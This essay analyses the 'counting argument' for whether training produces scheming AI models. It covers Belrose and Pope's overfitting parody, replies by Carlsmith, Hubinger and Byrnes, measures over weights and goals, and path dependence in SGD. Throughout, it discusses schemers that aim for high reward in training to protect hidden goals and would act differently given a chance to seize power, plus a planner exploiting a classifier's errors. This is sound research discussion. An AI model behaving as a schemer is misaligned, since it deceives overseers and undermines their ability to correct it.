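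Nobody can run such an experiment on the most capable models, because developers generally complete the full training of each one only once. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of computing costs, and Zhao and colleagues call large numbers of seeds prohibitively expensive at large scales. Evidence about a frontier model therefore has to come from smaller models or from repeating part of its training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, outcomes were divided at 0.5 billion weights but nearly uniform at 1.5 billion, so frequencies from small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

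## From weights to goals: what these measures say about scheming

Nobody can train a frontier model hundreds of times and count the schemers, so people who estimate the odds of scheming still rely largely on argument. Critics of the counting argument say the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Its defenders mostly reply that we should count weight settings or programs instead of behaviours. Even if the defenders are right, a measure over weights can't give us the odds of scheming until someone specifies which weights correspond to which goals.

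### The parody about overfitting

A network overfits if it gives the right answers on its training examples but does badly on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the form of Carlsmith's strict argument to overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to produce one of them.

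Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is therefore

$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx10^{430{,}100{,}828}$

The network trains on 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these functions get all 992 right. If we pick one of those at random, each of the other $N=99{,}999{,}008$ answers is right with probability $q=1/19{,}999$, so we should expect about 5,000 right answers out of 100 million. Belrose and Pope's software couldn't compute the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right, but a standard bound gives

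$P(\text{more than half right})\le\big(2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\big)^N<10^{-184{,}000{,}000}$

Real networks trained on this task do generalize. Wider networks, which can compute more functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones. Networks generalize even though they can overfit badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

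The fraction in the addition example is extremely small, but the prediction based on it is wrong because training makes some functions far more likely than others. If even 1 percent of training runs produce functions that get more than half of the new problems right, training gives such functions more than $10^{183{,}000{,}000}$ times the probability that equal weighting gives them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they reject in general. Applied to the angles at which a die can come to rest, for example, it wrongly predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. They extend the criticism to Carlsmith's hazy argument, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

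The parody is a good reason not to give every function equal weight, but it doesn't justify setting the chance of scheming at 0.1 percent, because rejecting one measure doesn't supply another. A theory on which training almost never produces schemers also requires a measure, just as Ismael argues that physical theories do.

### Does the parody affect the hazy argument?

In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob's dinner. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. We learn that Bob played golf last Saturday. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but we learn little from that mistake about where he eats. Carlsmith thinks we should still take seriously the possibility that he eats at a Chinese restaurant.

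Similarly, the fact that SGD doesn't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that SGD favours models that behave similarly on training data and new data. A schemer could fit this description, since it pursues the same goal in both cases. It would also do well on the ordinary test sets that researchers use to show that networks don't overfit.

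Belrose and Pope give reasons to think that training disfavours schemers in particular. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to behave very differently when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This is a better argument than a count because it concerns what training favours. But any useful model has to react sharply to some small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so we would have to measure this tendency for the relevant kind of behaviour before relying on it.

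Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference when we know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems reasonable to start by giving each resident a small probability. Belrose answers that this works because a detective cares about individual people, which gives a natural way to divide up the possibilities. Goals have no comparable division into equally likely kinds.

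This answer is a stronger objection to the strict argument than to the hazy one. The parody doesn't refute Carlsmith's modest claim that scheming is worth taking seriously, but that claim doesn't support any particular probability of scheming.

### Counting weights or programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, not the functions those programs compute. His example was a program that has to fit some points on a straight line. A program that memorizes the points can output anything elsewhere, so memorizing can produce many different functions. Drawing the line produces only one function, but many different programs compute it.

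Suppose we fill a long file with random bits and run it as a program. Suppose also that the program draws the line if its first 100 bits have particular values, and ignores the rest. If it instead stores the points in a table, 400 bits must have particular values, and the remaining bits determine what it does between and beyond the points. The line then gets $2^{300}$ times the share of files that the table does, even though the table allows far more functions. Counting files this way correctly predicts generalization, so the overfitting parody is no objection to it.

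Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said that his own arguments had always been about weight settings or programs. But in an earlier talk he had said that there was essentially one way to build a model that wants exactly what we want, and a huge number of ways to build a schemer. Critics pointed out that "essentially one way" can't be a count of weight settings. Even in the network that multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, every setting with $ab=1$ computes the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He also said that we don't yet understand parameter space well enough to do the count effectively.

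Belrose largely agrees about parameter space, but says the right measure there is the distribution from which programmers draw the starting weights. Belrose doesn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference. The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests, since both would replace a count of functions with something like the volume hypothesis. Tests of that hypothesis in small networks have had mixed results, and none compared the volume of parameter space occupied by schemers with the volume occupied by other models.

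### A hundred goals

Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. Suppose a model stores its goal in 20 bits. In the counting version, those bits are random, so the chance of getting one particular goal is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. In the simplicity version, a program that leaves the goal unspecified is 20 bits shorter than one that sets it to helpfulness, so it is $2^{20}$ times as probable. Both versions give the same factor of $2^{20}$ because they use the same measure, in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

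The equivalence holds for any measure of this type, but the odds depend on how many bits it takes to describe each goal. Suppose there are only 100 possible goals, of which one is what the developers intend and the other 99 would lead a model to scheme. We can weight the goals equally, or give each one a weight of $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits it takes to describe.

| Weighting | Bits for the intended goal | Bits for each schemer goal | Share of schemers |
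|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | – | 99% |
| $2^{-\text{bits}}$ | 10 | 20 | 8.8% |
| $2^{-\text{bits}}$ | 20 | 15 | 99.97% |

In the second row, the intended goal has a weight of 1/1,024 and the 99 schemer goals have a total weight of 99/1,048,576. In general, the odds in favour of a schemer are

$99\times2^{\,b_{\text{intended}}-b_{\text{schemer}}}$

so the two kinds of model are equally likely if the intended goal is about 6.6 bits shorter than the others.

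When we weight goals, the result still depends on both their number and their complexity. With 99,000 schemer goals instead of 99, each needing 20 bits, schemers get 99 percent of the weight even if the intended goal needs only 10 bits.

The number of bits depends on the language we use to describe the goals. A language with a short word for the intended goal might shorten that goal's description from 20 bits to 10, just as measuring cubes by area instead of length changed the odds in the cube factory. Belrose and Pope make the related objection that if "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, calling a goal simple only restates that it is likely. To choose the language without circularity, we would have to know how training represents goals.

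Byrnes accepts that other considerations favour honesty. Deception takes more computation, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and training may favour models that use less. He suspects this effect is tiny compared with the effect of counting, but nobody has measured either for goals.

### Are most goals misaligned on every reasonable measure?

Another participant in the same discussion asked what counting possibilities adds once we weight them. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender of the argument replied that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. In his version of the argument, most goals are misaligned by every measure that seems reasonable or that we can define reasonably well.

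This claim is stronger than the original because it would make the choice of measure unimportant. It resembles the claim that a gas is evenly spread in nearly all its states. The participants don't appear to have made this comparison, but it helps show what their claim would require.

For a gas, we could work out the fraction of uneven states and how much a measure could differ from the microcanonical one without changing the answer. The gas's motion also gave us a reason to reject measures that differed by more.

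Nobody has calculated the fraction for goals under any measure that describes training, or said which measures count as reasonable. If we call a measure unreasonable whenever it favours the intended goal, the claim becomes true by definition. The addition example shows that a measure can look natural, give an extreme fraction and still be wrong about trained networks.

The critic in that exchange also objected that the argument seems to rule out too much. Image classifiers and speech synthesizers work only because networks often generalize in the way people want. Language models trained to follow instructions mostly in English can also follow them in other languages. These successes are evidence against a general claim that training rarely gives us what we want. But the argument is about a model's goals, and the successes don't settle that narrower claim, because a schemer would do all of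 this too.

The debate resumed online in May 2026. One contributor compared counting goals to Bertrand's paradox and argued that we can't say what a "random" superintelligent system would want without describing the process that produces it. A commenter replied that almost any way of setting up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless we build in a lot of specific information. The contributor called this a counting argument about counting arguments, which needs a measure over measures and is open to the same objections.

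The commenter suggested, purely as an illustration, that a random network with superhuman intelligence might have a 1 in $10^{9999}$ chance of being friendly. He then guessed that starting from a model trained on human data might raise the chance to about 20 percent, and later training to about 50 percent. If the numbers were anything like these, the chance of friendliness would depend almost entirely on the details of training, and knowing the fraction of random networks that are friendly would barely help us estimate it.

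The contributor made the same point with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favoured them. We don't yet know whether we can build a training process that favours safe goals as reliably.

The contributor also suggested that we might decline to put a number on the risk. The commenter answered with a hypothetical bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. He argued that anyone who accepts the bet is implicitly assigning a probability. But accepting it only commits someone to a chance of survival above about one in a hundred billion, which rules out almost no probabilities.

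In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than building each one from nothing. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent similar, so evolution could turn one into the other with modest changes. Developers likewise start from human data and existing models, which supply much of the specific information that the commenter said we would have to build in.

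Gyges is right that we can't treat training as a random draw from all possible minds. So the number of bad minds matters less than which minds training can reach from where it starts. Gyges adds that small steps should rarely go suddenly wrong unless developers misjudge how far they have gone or how well they understand their models. But that misjudgment is the main worry with schemers.

### Which weights amount to which goals?

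Suppose we solve the earlier problems and obtain a density $\rho(w)$ that correctly describes the weights of trained models. To find the probability of a goal $g$, we would calculate

$P(g)=\displaystyle\int_{\{w\,:\,G(w)=g\}}\rho(w)\,dw$

where $G$ is a rule that assigns a goal to every setting of the weights. This is how a distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions, except that we know how to compute a network's function from its weights. Nobody knows how to compute $G$.

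Goals would play the role here that macrostates play for a gas. But every state of a gas belongs to exactly one macrostate, and it isn't clear that goals divide up networks this way. One network might fit several descriptions of its goal equally well, and another might behave too inconsistently to fit any.

How we define a goal can affect its probability even when we know the measure exactly. In the network with two weights that ends on the line $w_1+w_2=3$, suppose the starting weights are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After gradient flow, the response to the inputs (1, 0) follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If we say that a network favours its first input when this response is above 2, 24 percent of trained networks do. If we raise the threshold to 2.5, only 8 percent do. In a large gas, nearly all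 states count as "evenly spread" whether we require them to be within 1 percent or within 5 percent of an equal division. We have no evidence that the probabilities of goals are similarly insensitive to how we define them.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Carlsmith observed that some discussions of scheming treat a model as having a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues whatever is in it. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in explaining behaviour. They contrast it with goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is just our summary of the resulting behaviour.

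The difference affects where we could apply the principle of indifference. To avoid the principle's paradoxes, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that when one variable explains another, we apply it only to the one that explains, which is more fundamental. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, his rule might let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The overfitting parody spreads probability over behaviours, so it would then no longer parallel the argument about schemers.

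But a goal slot wouldn't be fundamental either, since training fills it. Its contents depend on the starting weights, the data and the update rule, so by Huemer's rule we should start with those. We already know the distribution of the starting weights, so we don't need indifference there. Goal realism therefore doesn't justify giving every goal the same probability.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces goal slots. A model that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information and skills that its current task doesn't require, which is inefficient. They also argue that even a component we would call an objective may not be the system's goal. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose many plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that exploit the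 classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

This is a fair warning against inferring what a system will do from the name of one of its parts. But the planner only chooses among proposals and doesn't understand its own situation, while a schemer must understand that it is in training. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that real systems would be more complicated, though they expect the same basic dynamics. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there and know how the ticket will help. If AI systems reason this way, they have goals in a fairly strong sense, but he agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if they don't reason this way.

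Reductionism about goals doesn't settle how likely training is to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation. So a schemer and a training saint would at least act differently if they had a safe opportunity to take power. We could define a schemer-like macrostate by how a model would act in that situation and ask how often training produces it, without deciding what goals really are.

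The relevant situations would still lie outside training. Belrose and Pope discuss Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at dots. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only has to produce creatures that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One reader objected that those situations can change, citing human birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution favoured people who had children, but it did so in conditions very different from modern ones.

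### When schemers fit the data equally well

If a schemer performs as well in training as a model with the intended goal, the two have the same loss. Methods that derive odds from the loss alone, such as the Gibbs distribution and energy-conserving descent, then give them different odds only if the two kinds of model occupy different volumes of weight space, and nobody has estimated that volume for schemers.

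SGD also responds to how much the gradient varies between examples. A schemer might differ from a training saint in this variation, or it might sometimes make mistakes that the saint avoids. In principle, even tiny differences could matter. If two regions have the same shape and the same noise strength of 0.001, the one with a loss 0.01 higher is about 22,000 times less probable under the Gibbs distribution. But these are long-run odds, and the later stages of real training don't run long enough to erase what the model learned earlier.

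The route training takes is therefore likely to matter. Two of Carlsmith's other arguments for expecting schemers concern this route. In the first, a model acquires a long-term goal as a by-product of learning to do well. It later realizes it is in training and starts aiming for high reward to protect that goal. In the second, training adjusts a model's goal until it reaches the nearest one that gets the highest reward. Because schemer-like goals are so varied, one of them may be close by.

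These are claims about gradient descent's basins of attraction. In the second argument, the number of schemer-like goals could matter, but only goals that SGD can easily reach from the path of training would count. Some maze agents keep their early preferences through later training, so such path dependence can occur, but we can't infer from them which goals a more capable model would acquire first.

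### How far the analogy with physics goes

The argument has the same basic structure as the one for a gas. We wouldn't need to know the exact measure if schemer-like goals outnumbered other goals by enough to outweigh any unknown bias in SGD.

The majorities proposed as illustrations are probably too small to show that schemers are more likely. In the example with 100 goals, a preference of 99 to 1 for the intended goal is enough to make the odds even. Even the ratio of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, in Carlsmith's toy calculation is far smaller than some of the differences in probability that Mingard and colleagues found between functions that fit the same data. Differences that large between goals could easily reverse such a majority, or favour schemers even more than the count does.

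Ordinary training shrinks volume in parameter space, so it has no counterpart to Liouville's theorem. We can use the distribution of the starting weights instead, but then we have to track how training changes it. If pretraining confines later training to one region of parameter space, as a partition confines a gas, the schemers in other regions don't matter, however many there are.

Developers can also change the dynamics, which physicists can't do. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few of the training levels was enough to change what many agents pursued, even though it didn't reduce the number of strange goals an agent could have had.
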